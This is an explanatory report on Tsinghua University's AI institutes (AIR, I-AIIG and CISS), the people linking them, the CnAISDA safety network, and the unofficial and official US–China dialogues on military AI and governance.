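# Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and the university's AI governance institutes

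## What the three institutes are and what each does

Three of the artificial intelligence (AI) institutes at Tsinghua University in Beijing are relevant to AI safety and governance. The Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) is an engineering institute that develops AI with companies. Its founder, Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, speaks publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a policy institute that studies how governments and international bodies can regulate AI. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a foreign policy think tank whose work includes unofficial talks with American and European experts on AI and international security.

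Tsinghua planned AIR and I-AIIG as parts of one scheme. At AIR's launch, Qiu Yong, then the university's president, described basic theory, international governance and industry as three "engines" for AI, according to Tsinghua AIR's *AIR Establishment and Contract Signing Ceremony Was Held* (2021). An Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018, was responsible for basic theory, I-AIIG for international governance and AIR for industry. CISS was not part of this plan. It is older than AIR and I-AIIG, and most of its scholars work on international relations.

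### AIR

AIR opened on 1 December 2020. Guests at the ceremony included the heads of the computer maker Lenovo and the search company Sogou, a co-founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee. That afternoon Zhang signed cooperation contracts with Lenovo, Baidu, the telecoms software company AsiaInfo and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory. AIR's mission, according to Tsinghua AIR's *About AIR*, is "to fuel the industrial upgrade and propel social advance with AI technologies". Yang Liu, a specialist in natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), became dean in 2025 after five years as executive dean, according to Tsinghua AIR's *About Dean*. Zhang is now founding dean.

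In a brochure, Tsinghua AIR (2022) reported that 78% of its research team had front-line industrial experience. The current staff includes former employees of Microsoft Research Asia, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), the retailer JD, Intel and the computer vision company SenseTime.

Tsinghua AIR's staff list has thirty entries, including visiting and former members. Large language models and "AI for science" are the most common interests, and the same person often has both. Wei-Ying Ma, a chief scientist, leads a drug discovery team and co-founded the company Helixon. Zaiqing Nie works on language models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and the life sciences, and is also chief scientist of the company PharMolix. Guyue Zhou runs a robotics laboratory at AIR and is chief scientist of DISCOVER Robotics. Others work on autonomous driving or on running AI models on phones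 and other small devices.

Driving was one of AIR's first fields, along with health care and connected devices. In May 2021 AIR and Baidu announced Apollo Air, a system meant to let cars drive themselves using only roadside sensors. AIR reported in a newsletter that year that the partners had equipped several road junctions in Beijing, Guangzhou and Cangzhou to test it.

A later newsletter, in which Tsinghua AIR covered the second half of 2025, gives a good idea of what the institute now produces:

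- Yang Liu's team built Agent Hospital, a simulated hospital in which AI doctors treat AI patients, from triage through diagnosis to the follow-up visit. AIR showed it to the British science minister, Patrick Vallance, and the Italian health minister, Orazio Schillaci, in November 2025.
- A joint laboratory with ByteDance reported on its first year. Its results included DAPO, a reinforcement learning method for training language models, and MemAgent, an agent for very long texts.
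- AIR's robotics team won the manipulation track of an international competition that drew 431 teams, with a model called X-VLA.
- The drug company AstraZeneca held a joint science day with AIR on cancer, and the two plan to work together on drug development.

The data centre operator GDS has also funded named professorships at AIR since 2021, and in November 2025 it agreed to continue for another five years.

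Neither the staff list nor this newsletter shows a group or project devoted to AI safety or governance. The closest match on the staff list is Yuanchun Li, an assistant researcher whose listed interests are "reliable artificial intelligence", intelligent software and ubiquitous computing. The 2021 newsletter listed system and network security among AIR's research directions, but that means protecting computers against attack, which is a different subject from the behaviour of advanced AI. The 2025 newsletter mentions AI governance only in reports of Zhang's engagements: a session on governing advanced AI at a United Nations summit, and a round table on superintelligence that Zhang joined remotely at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

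This is fairly weak evidence that AIR does no safety research. The list gives only the opening lines of each biography, and an AIR researcher could have published on, say, stopping language models from giving dangerous answers without it appearing in either place. Still, an institute with a safety group would normally advertise it, and AIR has had six years to do so. Tsinghua does have people who work on the technical evaluation of AI safety. Xu Wei presented safety benchmarks at a closed-door meeting in Shanghai in July 2026, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). But Xu is deputy director of a different body, the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS).

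### I-AIIG

Tsinghua approved I-AIIG in April 2020, according to the institute's *Overview*, though Qiu gave the date as June in the speech at AIR's launch. Its dean is Xue Lan, a scholar of science and technology policy who also chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. The institute's stated purpose is to research the theory and policy of global AI governance. It also aims to increase Tsinghua's influence and "to provide intellectual support for China's active engagement in this arena". Its people are policy scholars and younger academics, with non-resident researchers from other institutions and from business.

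Much of the research is social science. One paper on I-AIIG's home page reports that citizens contact their government less when AI systems answer them, and that the drop is larger when the system learns from data than when it follows fixed rules. Another examines why some governments adopt AI much more than others. The institute also writes for officials. In July 2026 Xue presented a consultation draft of a World AI Capacity Index covering 92 countries, described in I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). The index scores a country's ability to turn computing power, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value, and it combines regulation and development in the same score. According to the index, development is moving faster than governance in many countries. A companion series of reports documents how China uses AI in schools, finance, government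 services and transport.

United Nations bodies are I-AIIG's most regular foreign partners. The closest tie is a hub on "ethical and responsible" AI development, which the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research and teaching arm, announced on 7 April 2026 (United Nations University, 2026). A UNU hub is a formal collaboration in which a university does research and training on UN priorities. I-AIIG hosts this one on the Tsinghua campus, and Liang Zheng, a vice dean of the institute, coordinates it with Jaimee Stuart of UNU's institute in Macau. The plans include joint studies of AI risk monitoring, a book series, a dual master's degree and training for policymakers from developing countries. Most of these had yet to start at the launch, but the hub has since appeared as a co-organiser of I-AIIG's events.

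The hub was listed as a partner in an event that I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance ran in Geneva on 6 July 2026, during the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Nearly 200 people came. According to I-AIIG (2026), Xue argued there that scientists should keep "safe zones" where they can work together on AI safety regardless of relations between their governments.

Xue had already used the phrase before an American audience. On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the US Capitol on the risks AI poses to humanity's survival. Xue joined by video from China, where it was seven in the morning on 30 April, the date I-AIIG gives for the panel. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

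Asked whether the world had come together on AI as it had on nuclear weapons, Xue said it was trying but the efforts were fragmented. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) sets out his three reasons: the risks are uncertain, technology moves faster than rules, and rivalry keeps the major AI countries from cooperating. He said the Chinese government regulates quickly, accepts that the first version of a rule will have gaps, and fixes it later. It began with general principles, then passed laws on data and cybersecurity, and then wrote specific rules, such as those on generative AI. Xue acknowledged that the system "still has weaknesses and problems". He also rejected the idea of a US–China race and proposed that the two countries work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols.

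It is less clear how far Xue endorsed the gloomiest claims made that evening. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), all four panelists agreed that warnings such as Geoffrey Hinton's, of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, were not overstated. But in the two Chinese speakers' remarks in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng answers the question about extinction, while Xue talks about institutions and rules, as one would expect from a policy scholar. The event also drew criticism in Washington, where a *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

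### CISS and Track II dialogue

CISS was founded on 7 November 2018. Its founding chair is the former diplomat Fu Ying, and its director is Da Wei, a professor of international relations. On its website, CISS says it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". According to On Think Tanks' *Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Tsinghua University*, it makes recommendations to Chinese policymakers and explains China's ideas and policies to foreigners. CISS lists a small research staff of a director, three deputies, seven research and postdoctoral fellows and four doctoral fellows, plus a larger group of non-resident fellows and senior advisers.

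CISS comments on US–China relations, holds seminars and publishes a yearly survey of what Chinese people think about international security. Most of its output has little to do with AI. Its AI programme began in 2018, and the programme's longest-running project is a series of talks with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The talks started in October 2019 and had reached 14 rounds by August 2026, by CISS's count. CISS also held four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025.

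The programme started with autonomous weapons and has since widened. In 2026 CISS published a report on how terrorists and other non-state groups might misuse AI, and another on what "loss of control" over AI means. Its researchers found no settled definition of the term in Chinese writing. In July it held a seminar on military AI with participants from China's Academy of Military Sciences and the UN's disarmament research institute, and in October it held one on AI and biosecurity.

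The talks with Brookings are an example of Track II dialogue. Track I is official negotiation between governments. In Track II, the participants are scholars, retired officials and other experts who do not speak for their governments and cannot commit them to anything, which leaves them freer to try out ideas. Track II can also continue when official channels have closed. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, define it as "unofficial and informal contacts and interactions among intellectual elites". Both are at CISS. They write that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, so the governments could follow the talks without being represented in them.

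### The double meaning of *anquan*

In English writing about AI, "safety" usually means preventing accidents and systems that behave in ways nobody intended, while "security" suggests protection against an adversary, such as a hacker or a hostile state. Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both, including the "safety" in "AI safety". It is translated as "security" in CISS's name and in the title of *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a paper on military AI.

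Translators therefore have to choose, and their choices differ, which is one reason a single Chinese body can have more than one English name. A Chinese text on "AI *anquan*" may be about models that escape human control, cyberattacks, threats to the state, or quite possibly all three, and readers can only find out by reading beyond the title.

### The institutes compared

| | AIR | I-AIIG | CISS |
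|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1 December 2020 | Approved April 2020 | 7 November 2018 |
| Head in 2026 | Yang Liu | Xue Lan | Da Wei |
| Stated mission | Use AI to upgrade industry and advance society | Study global AI governance and support China's part in it | Serve China's foreign policy and national security |
| Staff | Computer scientists, many from industry | Policy scholars, with outside academics and business people | International relations scholars |
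| Typical output | AI models, robotics, technical papers, joint company laboratories | Reports, indices, academic papers, forums | Commentary, seminars, dialogue reports, surveys |
| Main audience | Companies and engineers | UN bodies, governments, policy scholars | Chinese policymakers and foreign experts |
| Work on AI safety or governance | No dedicated group found | The institute's whole subject | One programme among several |

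## The people who connect the institutes

Xiao Qian is the only person known to hold management posts at two of the three institutes, as a vice dean of I-AIIG and a deputy director of CISS. The other personal ties are honorary titles and seats on academic committees, which are boards of senior scholars that advise an institute but do not manage it. AIR has only these weaker ties, which depend on its founder, Ya-Qin Zhang, and on Andrew Yao, who heads a fourth Tsinghua institute, IIIS, and has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

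| Person | Position | Kind of tie | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao Qian | Vice dean of I-AIIG and deputy director of CISS | Two executive posts | I-AIIG page, undated |
| Fu Ying | Founding chair of CISS | Founder's title | February 2025 |
| Fu Ying | Honorary dean of I-AIIG | Honorary post | No current confirmation found |
| Andrew Yao | Academic committee of I-AIIG | Advisory seat | August 2026 |
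| Andrew Yao | Committee of AIR | Advisory seat | AIR page, undated |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Academic committee of I-AIIG | Advisory seat | August 2026 |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Founding dean of AIR | Founder's title | November 2026 |

### Xiao Qian and Fu Ying

I-AIIG's leadership page lists both of Xiao's titles. Xiao has held the I-AIIG post since at least 2023, when the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) listed Xiao as vice dean on an AI governance forum's website. Vice deans and deputy directors normally help decide what their institutes work on, so this tie is the most likely to affect everyday work. Xiao also takes part in CISS's talks with Brookings, and can presumably share anything useful from them with I-AIIG without an agreement between CISS and I-AIIG.

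Fu Ying's position is less clear. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that she leads CISS, but Da Wei is its director, so she probably does not run it from day to day.

Fu has also been honorary dean of I-AIIG, but it is unclear whether she still is. I-AIIG's leadership page lists a dean and two vice deans but no honorary dean. The author's notes to Fu (2025), *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*, and to Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* list her CISS title and her former government posts but no position at I-AIIG. A staff page or short biography could easily omit an honorary post, so these omissions don't prove that she gave up the title, but it would be unwise to count it as a current link.

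### Two academic committees

AIR's founder, Ya-Qin Zhang, is formally tied to I-AIIG through its academic committee. In August 2026 the first page of I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* listed eight people: Yao, Zhang Bo, Dai Qionghai, Gong Ke, Gao Wen, Ya-Qin Zhang, Guo Yike and Stuart Russell. Some are from outside Tsinghua, including Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Guo, who was provost of HKUST in 2023. The August 2025 version of the page, titled *Academic Members*, listed the same eight people.

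Yao's name comes first on the current list, but the list does not mark anyone as chair. Song and Luan (2021), in the *China Daily* article *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance*, called him chair of I-AIIG itself. Since Xue Lan heads the institute as dean, they probably meant that Yao chaired its academic committee, and he may well still do so.

AIR's committee page lists both eminent engineers and university administrators. It describes the first member as dean of IIIS, a Turing Award winner and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which fits only Yao. The committee also includes two other Turing Award winners (from Berkeley and Cornell), an emeritus Cambridge professor who works at Samsung's AI centre, the dean of Tsinghua's institute for network sciences, the founding dean of its vehicle school, and Zhang. The remaining thirteen are university officials, including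 a vice president and the directors of finance, the graduate school and laboratory management. An engineering institute needs such officials to get money, students and laboratory space.

None of the titles on AIR's page includes a post at I-AIIG or CISS. Yao and Zhang sit on committees at both AIR and I-AIIG, but I-AIIG's leaders do not appear to have a seat at AIR. This makes some sense, because scholars who write about regulating AI need engineers to tell them what the technology can do, while a laboratory working on robots and drug discovery can manage without policy scholars.

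Zhang has served on one other committee with Xue, I-AIIG's dean: the academic committee of the 2023 forum, which Xue chaired jointly with Harry Shum, chairman of HKUST's council. HKUST listed Zhang there as dean of AIR, a title he no longer holds.

### AIR's change of dean

AIR still called Zhang its dean on 9 June 2025, in *Congratulations! AIR Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Awarded the China Friendship Award* (2025), a notice about a government prize for foreign experts. In its newsletter for the second half of that year, AIR called Yang Liu dean and Zhang founding dean, so the change must have come between the two publications.

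AIR's *Research Team* clearly showed Liu as dean in November 2026, but some outside profiles are out of date. The World Economic Forum's *Ya-Qin Zhang* still gave the years of his deanship as "2020-now" in June 2026. AIR's newsletter also uses "Dean Zhang" in places, probably as a courtesy.

Besides language processing, Liu works on AI for health care and science. According to Tsinghua AIR, Liu chairs a committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and a committee on computational linguistics at the Chinese Information Processing Society. These are ordinary posts for a senior computer scientist, and AIR's profile lists no posts in AI governance.

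Zhang is still actively involved in AIR. In the second half of 2025 he represented it at the annual meeting of its joint research centre with AsiaInfo, hosted the British science minister and attended the signing of a robotics agreement. He also directs AIR's innovation centre in the city of Wuxi, which has its own budget and a deputy mayor on its management committee. He is due to supervise a doctoral student who starts in 2026.

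However, the change weakens the link between AIR and I-AIIG. Zhang, AIR's founder, is still on I-AIIG's academic committee but no longer runs AIR, and Liu, who now does, has no known post at I-AIIG or CISS. The committee seat does not seem to come with the deanship, because I-AIIG still listed Zhang in August 2026, well after Liu took over. If Zhang gave up the seat, Yao would still advise both institutes, but AIR might have nobody of its own at I-AIIG.

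### CnAISDA

Several of the same people work together in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. These government-backed institutes study the risks of AI, and some test new models. Britain and the United States announced the first two at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

Singer and colleagues trace the Chinese version to people who wanted China to have its own counterpart. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after Max Tegmark raised it. The next month the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety but did not specify which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the national institute. China was not among the ten founding members of an international network of safety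 institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), China was left out of such technical discussions at least partly because it had no institute.

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. I-AIIG organised the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Xue chaired it and Yao spoke about the need for international cooperation (I-AIIG, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event*, 2025). Fu, who led the Chinese scholars at the summit, presented CnAISDA at another event in Paris and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*.

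DigiChina found eight member institutions on CnAISDA's website, and I-AIIG named the same eight in July 2026:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two research bodies linked to the industry ministry: the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

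Some members evaluate AI models, but CnAISDA itself does not appear to. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. The document it presented in Paris is nevertheless fairly bold. It calls for scientists and governments to agree on red lines, and for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten human existence.

In CnAISDA's English name, "safety" comes before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be deliberate, with safety as the message for foreigners and development as the priority at home. The Chinese name also uses the word for "network" instead of "association", which describes CnAISDA better.

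It is unclear who runs CnAISDA. DigiChina found ten "experts" on CnAISDA's website but no director. Eight months later, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described Fu as the main public spokesperson, Yao as the source of scientific credibility and Xue as the policy expert, who also advises China's State Council. Singer and colleagues did not find Fu on the website, so her role seems to be informal. All three have other bases at Tsinghua: Fu at CISS, Yao at IIIS and Xue at I-AIIG.

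I-AIIG is connected to CnAISDA through its research fellows as well as its dean. At least four of the eight people named on the first page of I-AIIG's *Research Fellows* have taken part in CnAISDA. The computer scientist Tang Jie and the law professor Shen Weixing spoke at the launch in Paris. AI Frontiers found Xu Wei of IIIS and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory among the leaders listed on CnAISDA's website.

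It is unclear which part of the government CnAISDA answers to, if any. Fu wrote that it had government support, and I-AIIG said the same after the launch. According to an article in AI Frontiers, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has publicly confirmed this support. The same three people wrote that article and the study by Singer and colleagues, so the article updates the study's findings but does not independently confirm them. Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants a voice in international discussions, and less because it fears a catastrophe.

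Neither AIR nor Zhang has a known role in CnAISDA. Tsinghua is a member as a whole university, so AIR is included only in the way every other department is. I-AIIG did not name Zhang among the speakers at the launch, and AI Frontiers did not name him among the leaders. Singer and colleagues mention him only as a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that the British government set up. They do not name all ten experts on the website, so he could be one of the others. CISS, IIIS and I-AIIG co-hosted a CnAISDA workshop in July 2026, but AIR did not.

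AIR has ties to BAAI, one of CnAISDA's members. BAAI's former chairman, HongJiang Zhang, is on AIR's staff list, and the two institutions ran a joint research centre for more than three years. But the centre worked on personal health and drug development, which have little to do with CnAISDA's purpose.

### How much a committee seat proves

Zhang's advisory seat at I-AIIG is little evidence that AIR and I-AIIG work together. Russell has the same kind of seat, and nobody would conclude from it that Berkeley's computer scientists collaborate with I-AIIG. Institutes like to have famous names on their committees, and I-AIIG's list does not show how often the members meet or whether anyone follows their advice. At most, the seat shows that Zhang was willing to lend I-AIIG his name and that Xue's institute can easily reach him.

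Real collaboration usually leaves more evidence. AIR's joint centre with ByteDance, for example, has its own director and management committee. AIR's newsletter reports many such partnerships, including centres with AsiaInfo and BAAI, but mentions no joint centre or project with I-AIIG or CISS. The newsletter covers only six months, but it includes news as minor as free plane tickets for students, so it would probably have mentioned a joint programme on AI governance.

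Shared researchers would also be good evidence of a connection, but none of the eight fellows on the first page of I-AIIG's list appears on AIR's staff list. Nobody on AIR's list has an I-AIIG or CISS post in the opening lines of their biography. A joint grant would be better evidence, because both sides would have to agree on who does what and account for the money. According to Tsinghua AIR, Liu leads a project in a national AI programme. If I-AIIG's scholars had a share in such a project, for example to study how hospitals should regulate AI doctors, that would be far better evidence than Zhang's seat.

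Yao and Xue have co-authored at least one paper, "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", which appeared in *Science* in 2024. Singer and colleagues cite it as a sign that both men are concerned about losing control of AI. The paper is evidence that they share a view of the danger and are willing to state it publicly together. But Yao only advises AIR, so it does not show that AIR's own researchers work with I-AIIG's.

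I-AIIG and CISS do better by the same standard. Xiao is a senior manager at both and can commit time and people from each, and the two institutes have hosted at least one CnAISDA event together.

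## The unofficial security dialogues run by CISS

CISS has held unofficial talks on AI with three foreign partners. Two are Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the third is the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a conflict mediation organisation in Geneva. The Brookings talks are the oldest and the best documented, mainly because participants have started to describe them in public. The organisers have not named anyone from AIR as a participant or author.

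### How the Brookings dialogue works

The dialogue grew out of the World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua hosts in Beijing. In the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Xiao Qian recalled that after a session on AI at the forum in July 2019, Brookings asked Fu Ying whether Chinese and American experts could start a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped set it up at Brookings, said the founders feared an arms race between two countries that had little trust and few ways to talk about AI. They began with only two countries because, in Meserole's view, useful norms on nuclear weapons had also started between two countries and then spread.

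CISS and Brookings convene the talks with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Minderoo is the foundation of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. The teams meet in neutral countries, but met online during the COVID-19 pandemic. The ninth round was in Munich in February 2024, and the organisers planned the twelfth for the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference a year later.

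Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, headed the American team in January 2025. The American side also includes Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution. Xiao said the Chinese side draws on a pool of 20 to 30 experts. Not all of them attend every round. They also meet among themselves to discuss new military uses of AI.

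Much of the agenda comes from what the two teams write for each other. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on how it understood a topic. Meserole thought the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. Those memos showed each team that the other understood the dangers. Officials who believe the other country doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead have a reason to cut corners themselves.

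Later rounds added war games. The Americans and the Chinese take turns writing the scenarios, which have covered accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, AI-generated disinformation and the use of AI alongside nuclear weapons. Schneider writes hers so that nobody can tell which country made the mistake, and at some meetings Americans and Chinese have played on the same team. She said each side's choice of scenario shows what it fears most. The organisers do not appear to have explained who makes the final decision on the agenda.

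For the first few years the two teams published nothing, which Meserole said took the pressure off the conversations. They still keep the discussions and the full attendance lists private, though Xiao and Zhu wrote that government departments receive summaries. The public gets research reports from each side, three reports on terminology, and the occasional article or event. The newest report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, June 2026), consists of five essays by Chinese scholars. It draws on the dialogue but is CISS's own work, not a joint statement.

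### From private discussion to a published glossary

The glossary of AI terms is the clearest example of a private discussion that led to a public text. In the early rounds, participants could not be sure what the other side meant by basic terms because they had no common definitions. They had an encouraging precedent in the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022, after what Xiao described as ten years of difficult discussions.

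The two think tanks set up a working group on terminology, which Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, joined in September 2023. At the Munich round on 18 February 2024, the teams discussed the first six entries: lethality, unmanned systems, human-machine interaction, autonomy and automation, weapons systems, and autonomous weapons. According to Brookings, they compared the definitions that each government's own agencies had published. They did not try to write a single definition of each term. The first part of the glossary appeared on both institutions' websites in August 2024.

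Comparing definitions shows officials where a term means different things in Beijing and Washington. Dong gave the example of "meaningful human control", where the group tried to work out how each country's technology and security culture shaped its understanding of the phrase. Two teams seeking a shared definition of "autonomous weapons system" would probably settle on one vague enough for both to accept, which would make it useless in a crisis.

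The dialogues' unofficial status also limits what the glossary can achieve. Government definitions were already public, so the glossary adds only a comparison of them, which neither government has to accept.

### What the two sides agree on and where they differ

By April 2024 the teams had agreed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should follow international law, especially the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and on proportionate force. They also agreed that such weapons need appropriate human oversight or control, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. These principles are fairly general. Xiao said at the 2025 event that the dialogue had achieved its original aim of building understanding among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. New sanctions, for example, made meetings harder to hold.

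One difference is openness. Schneider said the United States had published and publicly discussed its policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for similar documents from China. In the June 2026 report, Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that the two countries' positions are "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit". Qi compares a Pentagon directive, which requires human judgment over the use of force and senior review of some autonomous weapons, with Chinese papers calling for prudence and for rules under the United Nations. But Schneider's complaint still seems fair, because the directive binds the American military, while the Chinese papers are about what all countries should do.

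The teams also differed over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. Hass had the impression that the Chinese participants were more doubtful about when or whether it would arrive. Dong gave both philosophical and commercial reasons, saying that Chinese investors want quick returns, so companies concentrate on applications. Lu Chuanying, a non-resident fellow at CISS, did not expect the methods of the time to lead to AGI. Xiao said that Chinese experts disagreed fiercely among themselves.

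This gap has probably narrowed since. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of its competitor Z.ai, now discuss AGI publicly. In the June report, Lu takes AGI seriously as a matter of national strategy, but argues that China is approaching it by spreading AI through the economy, while the United States concentrates on the most powerful models.

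On nuclear weapons, the Chinese authors want to go further than the principle of human control. Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He suggests that the two countries break these systems into steps, identify the risks at each one, and then agree on red lines. He also wants to extend the principle to other strategic weapons, and thinks the work of choosing which ones should begin in unofficial talks.

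Disinformation is the least developed subject. It has featured in the Brookings war games, but Dong writes in the June report that it has "barely entered the conversation" between the two countries and usually comes up as an accusation. Borrowing from the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, she proposes that when a suspicious video starts to spread during a crisis, the two governments take a few hours to consult and check it before responding politically.

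### The European and Carnegie dialogues

CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises all four. The participants came from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities. They began by sorting the risks into categories and then worked through two scenarios:

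- At sea, an AI system that advises commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a military one. The experts worried about poor training data, and about the lack of any standard way for agencies and countries to contact each other after such an incident.
- On land, an AI-enabled weapon causes harm that nobody intended. The discussion was about whether the designers, the operators or the people supervising them should be held responsible.

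The experts recommended starting with technical problems such as bias and unreliability, and building up to exchanging information about serious incidents. They also thought militaries should slow down some AI-assisted decisions to leave time for human judgment. This is sensible but hard to do, since speed is one of the main reasons to use AI in battle. The summary notes this tension and recommends inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers in future, which suggests that they did not regularly attend these four meetings.

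The Carnegie dialogue was a single online meeting on 3 April 2025, and it dealt more with civilian matters than with weapons. Da Wei of CISS and Rick Waters of Carnegie chaired it. According to Tsinghua CISS's *2025 China-U.S. Track II Dialogue* (2025), the first session was on cooperation and competition between China and the United States. Scott Singer, who later co-wrote the study of CnAISDA, explained how Americans assessed DeepSeek. In the second session, on the spread of AI to developing countries, Lu argued that governments want the technology but often cannot manage its risks. The participants agreed that the two countries should coordinate more on safety standards and share their experience of regulation. They also discussed a global system for monitoring the misuse of AI by non-state groups, apparently without settling on one.

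### Participants from AIR and I-AIIG

Xiao is the only person from I-AIIG among the named participants. Brookings introduced her in 2025 with both titles, but her essay in the June 2026 report and her September article give only her CISS title. She seems to take part on behalf of CISS, and I-AIIG has no visible role of its own.

None of the named participants is from AIR. The Chinese panellists at the 2025 webinar were Xiao, Dong and Lu, who also wrote the June report with Sun and Qi. The Carnegie summary lists Da Wei, Xiao, Dong and Lu on the Chinese side, and the summary of the European meetings lists no participants. CISS has not named its wider pool of experts, which could include an AIR researcher. But the talks are mostly about weapons and military escalation, which have little to do with AIR's work on robots and drug discovery.

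### The official talks

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI much less often than the think tanks have. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to open an official channel. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without common objectives the official talks could turn into a "ritual airing of grievances".

The channel produced one meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides agreed to discuss their concerns and share their approaches to AI risk, particularly from advanced systems, according to Xu and Sun (2024) in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He said the diplomats had not prepared it properly, so the delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*,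 see the make-up of the delegations as a problem and recommend pairing senior officials with real technical experts.

The two governments did not hold another AI dialogue for more than two years. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new one, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested that it could begin within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. It began four months later, on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for talks on trade and AI (The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

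A summit in Washington followed within days. The governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents but made no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also established a regular China-US AI Dialogue and scheduled its next exchange for November (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

On 10 November Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI models and to create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether the planned AI session took place, because a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the meeting, still listed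 it as due in November.

### Whether the unofficial talks influenced the official ones

Participants think the dialogues influenced the governments. China-US Focus published a Chinese account describing the unofficial dialogues as "an important foundation" for talks between the governments. In the June report, Qi writes that such dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example.

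The best example is the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl publicly connected this to the Brookings talks, and Forrest, who helps pay for them, went further and credited the glossary. The timing fits, since Brookings had published the same principle as a point of agreement seven months earlier. Officials could also have known about it from the summaries.

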